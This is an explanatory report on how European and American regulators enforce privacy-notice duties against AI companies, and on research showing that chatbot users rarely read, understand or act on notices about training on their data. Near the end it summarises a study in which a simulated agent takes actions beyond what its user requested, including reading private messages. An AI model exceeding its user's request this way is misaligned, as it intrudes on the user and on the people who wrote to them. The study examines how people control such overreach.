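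The dispute concerned the GDPR's "one-stop shop", under which a company with a base in the EU deals mainly with the regulator in that base's country. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, so each national regulator could act in its own country. On February 15, 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment and became its lead regulator. The Garante had opened formal proceedings about three weeks earlier and didn't finish them until November.

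The Garante argued that it only had to hand over continuing violations and could still punish those that had ended before February 15. Tribunale di Roma (2026) rejects this distinction, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless the first regulator has already made a final decision. The judge added that under the Garante's approach a court would have to examine the violations before it knew who was allowed to rule on them. Other national regulators had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

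OpenAI had raised ten objections. The judge accepted this one and left the other nine undecided, including the one to the transparency findings. The court therefore neither rejected nor confirmed those findings on their merits. It left open, for example, whether an exception in Article 14(5) excused OpenAI from informing non-users.

According to PPC Land (2026), the undecided questions now fall to the Irish regulator, at least in principle. A court of first instance issued the ruling, and Garante Privacy says it has temporarily removed the decision from its website.

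### The fine against Character.AI

On July 3, 2026, the Garante also fined Character Technologies €158,000, partly for its privacy notice. The American company operates Character.AI, which lets people, including teenagers, chat with invented characters. The fine was about 1% of the sum the Garante had demanded from OpenAI.

The Garante's announcement, as quoted in Help Consumatori's *Intelligenza artificiale, il Garante privacy sanziona Character.AI* (2026), mentions "shortcomings in the notice" but does not specify them. Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* lists the breached articles, including Article 12(1), on clear and accessible wording, and the main lists of required information in Articles 13 and 14. The company had therefore failed to give required information both to its users and to people whose data it had obtained elsewhere.

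The Garante also found that Character Technologies was late in assessing the risks to people's data and in appointing an EU representative. The company's age checks didn't work properly. Character Technologies said it blocked Europeans under 16, but in an April 2025 test the Garante registered as an Italian who gave his age as 15 (Mancino, 2026, *Intelligenza artificiale e minori, il Garante rafforza le tutele*).

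The company had made some improvements during the inquiry. The further measures in the announcement all concern minors. One, for example, is to make their profiles private by default. The company had 120 days to report on these measures, and none of them requires it to tell people about past uses of their data.

Italy could probably decide this case itself because Character Technologies had no EU establishment. Only companies without an EU establishment need a representative in the EU. Italy could probably also decide the case against Luka, the American maker of the companion chatbot Replika, for the same reason. The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025, and the EDPB lists Articles 12 and 13 among the provisions Luka breached. Luka has challenged the fine in court.

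### The 2026 coordinated action

The EDPB chose transparency as the subject of its joint enforcement action for 2026. According to the EDPB's *CEF 2026* (2026), 25 data protection authorities are checking whether organisations comply with Articles 12 to 14 of the GDPR. The action covers all kinds of data use, not just AI.

Each authority contacts organisations in sectors it chooses. The authority in the German state of Brandenburg, for example, is focusing on recruitment agencies. An authority can open enforcement proceedings at once, or it can gather facts first, without having to suspect a violation, and decide later whether to go further. The authorities compare their findings in the second half of the year, and the EDPB then combines them in a report.

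The reports on the four earlier actions each came out the year after the action began, so joint results on transparency are likely in 2027. They should show which parts of the duty are most often neglected, but they probably won't give a reliable violation rate for all of Europe, because each authority picks its own sectors and methods.

### What each remedy does about data already used

Fining a company doesn't remove anyone's data from a model or inform the people whose data is in it. The money goes to the state rather than to those people.

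An order to inform people, such as Italy's 2023 conditions, at least lets them object. Objecting can keep their data out of the next model, but the data is hard to remove from the current one. The OkCupid settlement didn't even require the company to tell users what had happened to their photos.

Regulators can also order a company to delete data it collected unlawfully. The company then can't train on those copies again or pass them on. But if training has finished, it keeps most of the benefit of having used the data.

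#### Deleting the model

In 2021 the FTC issued the best-known order to delete trained models, against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app called Ever. In 2017 the company had added a feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them. It later told users that it wouldn't apply face recognition unless they turned it on, but according to the FTC, the feature was on by default for most users, who couldn't turn it off.

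Everalbum also extracted millions of faces from users' photos, combined them with public datasets and used the result to develop face recognition that it sold to other businesses. In the settlement it had to delete:

- the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts, which it had promised to delete but kept;
- the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without users' express consent;
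- the face recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos.

Everalbum paid no fine but had to delete its models. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, welcomed this because the agency had previously let companies keep technology built with improperly obtained data. The FTC has used the remedy again, for example in 2023 against Amazon's camera company Ring, which had to delete models derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully.

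EDPB Opinion 28/2024 accepts that European regulators may also order a developer to erase a whole dataset or even the model, if that is proportionate. The Garante did not order deletion in the OpenAI case, and no European regulator appears to have done so for a large general-purpose model.

Deletion is the only one of these remedies that takes away what the company gained from the data, and it protects people who never learn about the violation. It suited the Everalbum case because the models had a narrow purpose and the FTC could trace them to particular photos. Deleting a large language model would also destroy what it had learned from lawful material and disrupt the work of everyone who relies on it. A regulator would struggle to show that deletion was proportionate if the developer could instead filter the model's answers or leave the data out of the next version.

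Delay weakens the remedy further. In July 2024, OpenAI replaced GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT that the Garante had examined. By the time of the decision that November, deleting GPT-3.5 would have been a much smaller loss to OpenAI than in 2023.

#### Damages

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, people can claim compensation for damage, including distress, caused by a violation. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case against Austria's postal service, which had used an algorithm to guess people's political leanings. The claimant had never agreed to this and was upset that it linked him with a particular party. The court held that a violation alone isn't enough for compensation, but that the damage needn't be serious.

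Compensation for individuals is small. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that people whose data had been scraped from Facebook had suffered damage simply by losing control of it, but suggested about €100 as a suitable amount, which few people would sue for alone. Someone whose data was used for training would also have to find out about it and show that their data was included, which is hardest when the company has disclosed nothing.

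Claims can become expensive if a law sets a fixed sum per person and many people sue together. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to users in Illinois, whose faces it had scanned without written consent to suggest names for people in photos. Users who filed a claim got nearly $400 each. In November 2021, several months after a judge approved the settlement, Facebook said it would shut down the feature and delete more than a billion people's face templates. It cited wider public concern about the technology, so the lawsuit may have been only one of its reasons.

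### Do the penalties deter?

| Case | Start | Decision or settlement | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Italy | ChatGPT's launch, November 2022 | November 2024 | €15 million | Annulled in March 2026 |
| Replika, Italy | Garante's first order, February 2023 | April 2025 | €5 million | Challenged in court |
| Character.AI, Italy | Start of inquiry, November 2024 | July 2026 | €158,000 | 120 days to report on new measures |
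| OkCupid, US | Transfer of photos, September 2014 | March 2026 | No fine | New limits on what it may tell users |
| Everalbum, US | Face recognition feature, 2017 | 2021 | No fine | Models to be deleted |
| Facebook, Illinois | Face scans, 2011 | 2021 | $650 million | Upheld on appeal and paid |

Apart from the Illinois case, these penalties look too small and too late to deter a large AI company. The OpenAI fine was about 1.6% of the company's 2023 revenue, and OpenAI could have settled by paying half the fine within 60 days. The Garante thought the violations had given OpenAI a competitive advantage, and even if the fine had stood, it would have come long after OpenAI gained that advantage.

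Large fines also often fail or stall on appeal. In the same month as the OpenAI ruling, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million fine that Amazon had received in 2021 over targeted advertising. Neither company won by showing that it had complied with the GDPR. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the rules, but found that the regulator hadn't properly assessed fault and proportionality.

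Few GDPR cases end in a fine. PPC Land, citing EDPB figures, puts the share at 1.3% between 2018 and 2023. In 2025 Portugal's regulator opened 3,201 cases and imposed two fines totaling €47,000. These figures understate the risk for a large AI developer, because they include many minor complaints that a regulator can settle with a letter.

PPC Land also repeats a claim by noyb that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of its fines against large companies. Much of the rest was under appeal, so the low figure mostly reflects a slow process rather than companies avoiding the fines permanently. Still, a company deciding whether to announce its training plans has little reason to fear a fine it might pay in five years.

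The 2023 block probably worried OpenAI more than the fine, since the company lost access to all of Italy for about four weeks. The Garante also blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, and that ban was still in place more than a year later.

### Is advice better than fines?

Regulators, especially the Irish one, reply that advice before launch changes more products than fines do. Products are easier to change at that stage, and a company has less reason to fight a recommendation in court than a penalty. The Irish regulator has advised on about 180 AI products before launch, far more than European regulators have fined.

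The best evidence that the disclosure duties are enforced comes from changes companies made to their products. Meta paused its European training plans for nearly a year, then resumed them with clearer notices and a simpler objection form. LinkedIn reduced the amount of data it used. The Cross-Border Data Forum criticizes how few formal decisions there have been, but it credits regulators' interventions with real improvements that the companies wouldn't have made on their own.

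However, some of the most effective interventions were orders or lawsuits, not advice. OpenAI added its objection form while the Garante was blocking ChatGPT. In August 2024, the Irish regulator asked the High Court to stop the social network X from training Grok on European users' public posts. X agreed to stop using the disputed posts, and the case ended that September, but the regulator opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025.

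The number of reviews doesn't prove that advice works better either. The Irish figures count what the regulator recommended, not what companies changed. Outsiders can't compare the plans with the finished products because the plans are confidential. Voluntary reviews also miss companies such as OkCupid, Clearview and Everalbum, which didn't consult a regulator first.

Advice also sets no precedent. When Ireland's regulator persuades Meta to improve a notice, smaller developers see the notice Meta eventually published but don't learn which earlier version would have been unlawful. A final decision against OpenAI could have established whether "improve our services" adequately describes AI training. The Garante said it doesn't, but since the annulment no developer has to treat that as settled law.

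## Do people learn from privacy notices what happens to their data?

Most people learn little from privacy notices about what AI companies do with their data. Many notices don't explain whether the company trains on what users type, and few people read the ones that do. In a British survey, most regular chatbot users didn't know that companies could train on their data. European law requires notices to be concise and in plain language, but chatbot companies' notices are longer and harder to read than ordinary software notices were before chatbots.

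A ChatGPT user might never open OpenAI's privacy notice. Another might read that the company uses chats to "improve" its services and assume this means fixing bugs. A third might understand that it means training but fail to find the setting that turns it off. A shorter notice might get more people to read it, and plainer wording might prevent the misunderstanding, but neither would help if the setting is hard to find or doesn't do what users expect.

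### What AI companies disclose

The Stanford study *User Privacy and Large Language Models* gives the most detailed picture of what leading American chatbot developers tell their users. King and colleagues examined Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to other policies. They also opened a new account with each chatbot and collected the policies a new user would come across. They coded the resulting 28 documents by hand for practices such as training, storage and sharing, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law. A second team member reviewed the coding.

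The evidence that all six companies train on users' chats by default is weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policy didn't mention AI training. The researchers relied on a short notice in Amazon's Nova chatbot that the company might keep users' content to improve its services, "including AI models".

The companies differed more in how long they kept chats. Google's default for Gemini was 18 months, while Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Meta wrote that it keeps information "as long as we need it" for purposes that include providing its products and protecting its interests, so users can't work out when it will be deleted.

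Four of the six companies seemed to train on teenagers' chats. Google did so only if the teenager opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13 and didn't mention treating teenagers differently from adults, so King and colleagues concluded that these companies probably trained on teenagers' chats by default. Because they inferred this from what the companies didn't say, it could be wrong for any of the three. Microsoft excluded under-18s from training. Anthropic didn't allow them to have accounts but didn't check ages. OpenAI now lets parents who have linked their account to their child's decide whether it trains on the child's chats.

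The documents were least informative about what happens to chats between collection and training. Only Microsoft listed the personal details it removes before training, such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. Other companies may remove them too, but users couldn't learn this from the documents. None of the six companies explained whether or when it separates stored chats from users' identities.

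Even the information that companies did publish was often hard to find. In nearly every case, the main privacy policy left out practices that the researchers found in a secondary policy or help page. For ChatGPT, they had to consult six documents. They note that most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the secondary ones, so a customer who reads every email could still miss a change to the rules on training.

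#### Smaller companies

These six companies have large legal departments and attract a lot of scrutiny. Cybernews, a cybersecurity news site, included much smaller companies in its *AI Trustworthiness Ranking 2026*, published on August 18. It read the privacy policies of 500 AI companies in 36 countries. According to *AI Privacy Gap Found in 63% of Free AI Tools Character* (Chen, 2026), 42% of the policies didn't mention training on user data, and another 21% explained it only vaguely.

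Compare the Cloud's *Two Thirds of AI Companies Won't Tell You Whether They Train* reports that 9% of the policies never mentioned how long the company keeps data or when it deletes it, and 56% were too vague for a reader to find a specific retention period. Larger companies explained their practices more clearly than smaller ones.

Cybernews counted what the policies contain, so the 42% doesn't measure how many companies train in secret. A company that doesn't train on its users' data may see no reason to mention training. Chen therefore goes too far in writing that 63% of free AI tools "hide" their training, especially since the sample consisted of AI companies in general. But users still can't tell from a policy that doesn't mention training whether the company trains on their data.

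#### Is disclosure improving?

Developers also disclose less about data in their other publications than they did a year earlier, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This annual study scores companies that build large general-purpose models on how much they publish about those models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. Part of the fall may come from a harder test and a different group of companies, because the 2025 edition added questions about how companies acquire data and use data from users, and it rated Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

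Naidu (2026), in *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses*, reviewed the policy changes that Open Terms Archive recorded during 2025 and found that large technology companies were gathering more data for AI training, including people's conversations with AI.

### Which chatbots train on chats now

By December 2026, consumer chatbots normally trained on users' data by default. AI Policy Log's *AI opt-out checker*, which summarises companies' own pages, listed 15 of 27 AI tools as doing so as of its last check on December 2, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI.

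| Chatbot | Default for personal accounts | How to refuse | What users may overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Trains on chats | A switch in the settings, or a request through OpenAI's privacy portal | Rating an answer can put the whole conversation back into training |
| Claude | Trains on chats | A switch in the settings | Leaving it on also extends storage from 30 days to up to five years |
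| Gemini | Trains on chats | Turning off "Keep Activity" | Google then generally doesn't save chats, so users can't easily return to them |
| Meta AI | Trains on chats | An objection form in Europe; no clear route in the American policies of May 2025 | Objecting doesn't cover what friends post about the person |

OpenAI is quite open about its default for training on user data. Its help page *How your data is used to improve model performance* covers the default, the opt-out and the exception for ratings. A user who finds the page learns most of what they need to know about training in a couple of minutes.

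People who compare privacy policies for a living have reached opposite answers about whether Microsoft trains on Copilot chats by default, so an ordinary user can hardly be expected to get it right. King and colleagues found that Microsoft trained on the chats unless users opted out, but AI Policy Log lists Copilot as not training by default. Microsoft may have changed its practice since May 2025, or the two may have looked at different versions of the product.

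### Why people don't read the notices

Reading every privacy notice would take an unreasonable amount of time. In 2008, Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Faith Cranor of Carnegie Mellon University estimated that an American internet user visited about 1,460 different sites a year, and that reading each site's privacy policy once would take around 244 hours. The policies they measured, from 75 popular American websites, ranged from 144 to 7,669 words. According to Out-Law News, the average was 2,500 words, which takes ten minutes to read at a typical speed of 250 words a minute.

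The same calculation for ChatGPT gives a much smaller number, but only because it covers a single service. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected 22 versions of OpenAI's privacy policy from between February 2021 and June 2025, with an average length of 2,797 words. That takes about 11 minutes to read. OpenAI's page on training has roughly 500 more words, but for the instructions on switching off training it sends readers to yet another page. If a user reads the policy and four help pages of that length, the total is

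(2,797 + 4 × 500) ÷ 250 ≈ 19 minutes.

This estimate is rough because it uses the average length of older policies and assumes the length of three of the help pages. But it is close to the figure in Cawley (2026), *Privacy policies on top LLMs take over 20 minutes to read*. Grok's users have more to read, because xAI's policy averaged 5,646 words, which takes nearly 23 minutes to read even without any help pages.

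Nineteen minutes isn't much time to spend on a service that someone uses every day and tells about his sister's illness. But he would need similar time for his email provider, his bank and every app on his phone, and again whenever their policies change. OpenAI's 22 versions work out to about one every two and a half months. According to *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), users probably don't read such updates, just as they tend not to read the original terms.

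#### The fictitious social network

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested what people do when shown a privacy policy by asking 543 university students to sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious new social network. About three quarters chose a quick sign-up option that skipped the policy. Those who opened the policy spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though it would have taken around half an hour to read.

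The researchers had hidden two absurd conditions in the terms of service. Users agreed to let NameDrop share their data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and to hand over their first-born child as payment. About 98% of participants missed them.

Students joining a social network probably take less care than patients choosing a health app, but even a more cautious group is very unlikely to have read for 30 minutes. The study also measured what people did instead of relying on their own accounts of their reading, as surveys do.

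#### Meta's messages to its users

A message sent directly to users should reach more people than a policy on a website. The best figures on this concern the messages in which Meta told Europeans in 2025 that it would train AI on their posts. noyb (2025) paid the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany. About 73% had heard of Meta's plans, but many of them must have heard from the news or from other people, because far fewer remembered Meta's own messages:

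- 40% of Instagram users remembered the notification in the app;
- 39% of Facebook users remembered the email;
- only 21% of people aged 16 to 30 remembered being told by Meta, compared with 48% of those over 60.

noyb opposes the training and was considering a class action against Meta, so it had an interest in the result. It claims that Meta "made sure" fewer than half of users saw the warnings, but the survey measured memory, and some people will have seen the email and forgotten it. noyb also applies the German percentages to all of Meta's roughly 274 million users in the EU to conclude that 68.5 million never heard of the plan. That is shaky, because the story may have received more or less attention in other countries.

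Even so, the survey is useful evidence that notices can miss many users. Meta contacted its users through two channels after discussions with a regulator, and the press covered the story widely, but over a quarter of the German users surveyed still hadn't heard about it. A less famous company that sends one email with a vague subject line will probably reach a smaller share of its users.

Some people learn how their data is used only years later. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms based on social media comments, quotes someone who had just discovered that a platform's partner had been training on users' posts "for the last two years". When someone misses a notice, as in this case, their posts can be used for years before they have a chance to object, though one comment can't show how common this is.

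### Why readers don't understand them

Tao and colleagues measured how difficult chatbot policies are to read. They collected 74 versions of policies from nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. The average policy had 3,346 words, about 54% more than the average for ordinary websites and software in 2019.

To measure difficulty, they used the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

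0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The median chatbot privacy policy scored 15.7 for reading difficulty in 2025, up from 14.8 in 2023. A text with 30 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word would score about 16, which corresponds to the end of a four-year college degree. The median for ordinary software was 13.2 in 2019. Those policies may also have become harder to read since then, so the comparison doesn't prove that AI is the reason for the difference.

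The formula measures only the length of words and sentences. It would rate "We may improve our services" as suitable for a ten-year-old, although hardly anyone could tell from it what the company will do. Tao and colleagues therefore counted the sentences with at least one vague word, such as "might" or "sometimes". These made up 75% of sentences in chatbot policies in 2025, down from 81% in 2023. The figure for ordinary software was 72% in 2021, so chatbot policies are only slightly vaguer.

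The researchers suggest several reasons for the vagueness. Companies change their products quickly and may not want to rewrite the policy each time. They also want one text that works under the laws of many countries. And the behaviour of an AI model is hard to describe precisely without oversimplifying.

In privacy notices, the word "improve" probably misleads readers more than "might" does. Italy's regulator found in its OpenAI case that readers don't connect "improve" with AI training, so a person can read a notice carefully, understand every word, and still get the wrong idea of how their data will be used.

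#### What people know about data use

Many readers also lack the background knowledge to fill in what a notice leaves out. For *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (2023), Joseph Turow and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested 2,014 American adults on 17 true-or-false statements about how companies use data and what the law allows, and 77% got nine or fewer right. More than eight in ten didn't know that the federal medical privacy law doesn't stop health apps from selling users' data to marketers.

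The test didn't cover AI or any particular notice, so it doesn't measure how well people understand OpenAI's policy. But someone who believes the law already forbids a practice has little reason to check a privacy notice for it.

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) surveyed 3,270 British adults in 2024, about a third of whom used a chatbot at least once a week. Most of these regular users didn't know that companies could train models on their data or that they could opt out. Awareness may have grown since then, because the disputes over AI training by Meta, LinkedIn and Google received a lot of publicity. In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis cites another British result, that 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks.

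People do care what happens to their chats. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), a survey of ChatGPT users, 82% considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents rated it as more sensitive than the contents of their emails but less sensitive than their text messages.

#### What people think training means

People can know that a company "trains on chats" without knowing what that involves. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) asked people how different privacy controls would affect their willingness to talk to a chatbot about their feelings. Being able to delete chats made them much more willing than being able to opt out of training did.

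One participant felt unable to decide, saying, "I don't really know enough about how AI models are trained." Others weren't sure whether their chats would train only their own copy of the chatbot or a model that everyone uses. If Claire's brother believes that training only makes his own chatbot more helpful, he will see no reason to worry about the privacy of his sister's diagnosis, and he will think that using the switch would make his chatbot worse.

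The result may also explain why companies don't advertise the opt-out. People could see deletion as a benefit, but they learn from a training opt-out that the company wants to train on their most personal conversations. Some participants described this as a betrayal.

#### Whose fault is the misunderstanding?

In *What Users Ask, Policies Miss*, Liu, Huang and colleagues compared users' privacy concerns about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek with the companies' policies. In January 2026 they collected discussions of these chatbots from seven Reddit forums. With help from GPT-5, they extracted 4,994 privacy concerns, checked each against the relevant company's policies (33 documents in all), and found 3,137 mismatches.

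In half of these, the policy was at fault, mostly because it didn't address an AI feature or described a practice too vaguely. In the other half, the policy covered the point but the user didn't know this or didn't believe it. Lack of awareness alone accounted for 41% of all mismatches.

The results differ greatly by topic, as these counts from the study's data show:

| Topic | Mismatches | Policy doesn't address the AI feature | Policy is vague | User is unaware of what the policy says | User distrusts the policy |
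|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on users' data | 248 | 58 | 7 | 149 | 34 |
| How long the company keeps data | 365 | 44 | 190 | 115 | 16 |
| What the chatbot remembers about the user | 306 | 294 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

Information about training is usually available but doesn't reach people. The most common problem with storage periods is that the policy doesn't state them clearly. Information about memory was almost never available. Telling people to read the policy would therefore be reasonable advice for training but nearly useless for memory.

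These counts describe people who discuss privacy on Reddit, who probably know and worry more about it than most users. GPT-5's sorting was also imperfect. Experts accepted 92% of the 355 mismatches they reviewed, but GPT-5 agreed less well with people who classified a separate sample without seeing its answers.

A case can be labelled "User is unaware" without the user being at fault. Liu and colleagues counted a policy as covering a point if the relevant text appeared anywhere in the company's documents, even on a help page that nobody could be expected to find. They also describe an earlier experiment in which people read chatbot policies. Many skimmed and missed important information, but those who read carefully were still worried about training and deletion.

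### When people know but can't act

Few people seem to opt out of having their data used for AI training. Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 211 chatbot users in which 7% had opted out, and many were wrong about what opting out or asking for deletion would do. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, 14% of those shown the opt-out had used it in earlier conversations about their feelings.

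The German survey suggests that people who don't opt out aren't all content with the training. Only 7% of Meta's users there said they wanted Meta to train AI on their data. That question was about social media posts, noyb paid for the survey, and many of the other users may have been indifferent. But if even a third of chatbot users objected to training, a 7% opt-out rate would mean that most of those who objected hadn't opted out.

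#### Defaults and scattered settings

The main reason is probably defaults, which King and colleagues consider most powerful when a setting has no visible effect. Users notice if text is too small, but ChatGPT looks and works the same whether or not OpenAI trains on their chats, so nothing reminds them to check the setting.

People who do look may find several overlapping controls. ChatGPT has a switch for training and a separate "temporary chat" mode. OpenAI's coding tool Codex has a separate setting for training on a user's whole working environment, which the ChatGPT switch doesn't affect. One Reddit user in the study by Liu and colleagues asked whether turning off training gave the same protection as a temporary chat, which isn't explained next to the switch. According to OpenAI's help page, both keep new chats out of training, but only a temporary chat also stays out of the user's history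 and the chatbot's memory.

Some privacy controls make people give up an unrelated feature. Gemini users who turn off "Keep Activity" generally can't continue a chat later, which would be a problem for someone using it to draft a long report. Christakis observes that this pushes people to leave the setting on even if they would rather not contribute their chats.

#### Misleading design

The label on a control can also mislead people, even when the control is easy to find. In ChatGPT, the switch for training is called "Improve the model for everyone". King and colleagues regard this as guilt-shaming, a design that makes people feel selfish for refusing. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether the wording changes anyone's decision. A simpler objection is that the label doesn't contain the word "training", so a user who has just read about AI training may scroll past it.

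The switch used to have a clearer name. A user quoted in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) remembered that it had mentioned "model training", and complained that the guides still described the old version. The new setting is better in one way, because people who refuse training no longer lose their chat history.

The exception for ratings is more troubling. At least two of the five companies that Christakis studied have one, and they give no warning when a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Someone who has switched off training has no reason to think that a rating would override that choice.

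Other obstacles appear only in users' complaints. A person quoted in *Move Fast and Mend Things* tried to keep their messages out of AI training and was told to send screenshots proving that the company's models had personal information about them. Hardly anyone could do that, because people can't look inside a model. Another person said their privacy settings kept switching back after updates, and had started keeping a dated record of the settings. A ChatGPT user made a similar complaint about the setting that controls whether chats are used for training.

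None of these reports proves that a company reset anyone's choice. People may misremember a setting, or an update may have added a new setting next to the old one. But users can't check this independently unless they keep a dated list of their privacy settings, which is more work than most people will do.

#### Resignation

Many people dislike what companies do with their data but eventually stop trying to influence it because they feel that they can't. Researchers call this digital resignation. In an American survey that Turow and colleagues published in 2015, 58% agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and that they had come to accept having little.

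Resignation may help explain why people use AI tools that worry them. S&P Global's *Are we the data?* (2026), a survey of American consumers, found that 54% had used generative AI and 51.3% named data privacy as a worry about it, making it the most common worry. Some of the worried users, though, will have reasonably decided that the benefits are worth the risk.

Some users leave on the setting that allows training on their data because they are happy to help, some because they never saw the notice, and some because they have given up on controlling their data. A company can't tell from its own records which group a user belongs to.

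## Would better notices prevent incidents?

Better notices would probably prevent some secret transfers of data, because executives who have to announce a transfer may decide against it. Better notices would do much less about training that is on by default, scraping, or AI agents that read private messages. In experiments, a better design can help people understand a notice or be more careful about what they type, but there is little evidence that it changes whether they agree to the data use.

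### Four kinds of incident

A clear notice can lead a company to reconsider and drop a practice, or it can let people keep their own data out. Sometimes it only helps make the practice lawful.

| Incident | Would a clear notice have stopped it? | Could people have avoided it? | Would notice have made it lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret transfer (OkCupid) | Probably | Yes, if they read the message | In the US, largely; in the EU, probably not |
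| Training on by default (LinkedIn, Google, Meta) | No | Yes, if they noticed and found the switch | In Europe, it can tip the balance |
| Scraping (Clearview, AI developers) | Unlikely | Only the few who heard of it | Not for Clearview; it can help an AI developer |
| Agent reading messages | Unlikely | The user could, but not the people who wrote to them | Probably not, if the company trains on the messages |

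OkCupid had promised to tell members and let them opt out before it shared data with a company like Clarifai. An honest message would have read roughly, "We are giving your photos to a face analysis company in which our founders have invested." It's hard to imagine the executives sending that. Having to send it could have deterred them even if nearly every member would have deleted it unread, because one journalist among the members might have reported it. A vague sentence about sharing data with "partners" would not have embarrassed the company.

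Companies that train AI on user data by default usually announce it. LinkedIn, Meta and Google all did, then went ahead. Publicity later led Google to agree to let people refuse without losing their search history, but it didn't end the training. A notice helps only the users who see it and change the setting, and few do. Meta's notice also helped the company considerably, because the court in Cologne counted it and the opt-out in Meta's favour.

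With scraping, the most useful readers of a notice may be the people who run a website or platform, because they can tell crawlers to stay away, but this is a poor substitute for asking the people concerned. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), a study of scraped collections of images and text, found that the people who run a website often don't own the material on it. Often they haven't chosen whether to opt out either. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) studied how websites signal that they don't want AI developers to train on their pages, and found that one platform's default setting produced about three quarters of the opt-outs on its lists of Czech and Slovak sites. A single platform that reads a developer's announcement can therefore protect far more pages than thousands of individuals could, if the crawlers obey. But it also decides for authors who would have been glad to contribute.

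#### What people let an agent read

An agent can ask its user before it opens anything private, which is about as clear and timely as a notice can be. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people then say no. 113 Americans who don't work in software supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions, including reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. Each prompt described the action and the data involved in plain language.

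Among people who had to approve every action, 35% let the agent read the messages, compared with 43% when an AI model handled routine actions and passed only the doubtful ones to the user. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action. Of the 23 people in this group who chose "ask" for private data, 17 (74%) let the agent read the messages when prompted. Two more had chosen "allow", so the agent read the messages of 19 of the group's 35 members (54%).

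The rule itself protected only the ten people who had chosen "never". Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, including those who approved most of the agent's requests. The participants had no real messages at stake, so they may have been more careless than they would be at home. Even so, the results suggest that people often agree to a clear prompt, and the people who wrote the messages never see it. The technology companies' promise to the Irish regulator not to train on such messages doesn't depend on how anyone answers a prompt.

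### Experiments with better notices

In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. Everyone had to scroll through the same privacy policy, but the researchers presented it in six ways. The parents then took a six-question quiz on the main terms and needed at least five correct answers to pass.

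| Design | Passed at the first attempt | Found the process a burden |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| Highlighted terms | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Highlighted terms, one section per page, at least five seconds on each | 30.6% | 24.5% |
| Highlighted terms with short explanations | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Highlighted terms with explanations, one section per page, at least five seconds on each | 14.5% | 43.6% |
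| Plain text followed by seven illustrated slides | 41.7% | 31.2% |

The slides did best, but their lead over plain text wasn't statistically reliable once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Parents who got the slides had also seen the main terms twice. In the last three designs, anyone who failed had to review the material and retake the quiz, which probably explains some of the annoyance.

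More discouragingly, parents who understood the policy agreed to it about as often as those who didn't. In the three designs without a second quiz, 97.3% of parents who failed the quiz agreed, as did 96.9% of those who passed. They may have found the terms harmless, and no child was really going to use the app. Even so, a better explanation would probably have changed few decisions here.

Ma and colleagues tested a standard called demonstrably informed consent, under which a company must be able to show that people understood the important terms, so parents who failed both quizzes couldn't agree. Across the three designs with a second quiz, 84 of 151 parents (56%) never passed. At that rate, a company that applied the standard would turn away more than half of its willing customers.

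The layered notices that European regulators recommend have a mixed record. In a 2009 experiment with more than 700 people, McDonald, Cranor and colleagues found that readers answered questions faster with layered notices than with full policies, but less accurately, probably because they relied on the short first layer even when the answer was in the long one.

#### Warnings while people type

A warning may be more useful when someone is about to send a message than when they sign up. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) describes an imitation of ChatGPT with a panel that appeared when a user tried to send names, addresses or similar details. Users could use the panel to remove the details, replace them with invented ones or make them less specific. It also had a shortcut to the setting that turns off training.

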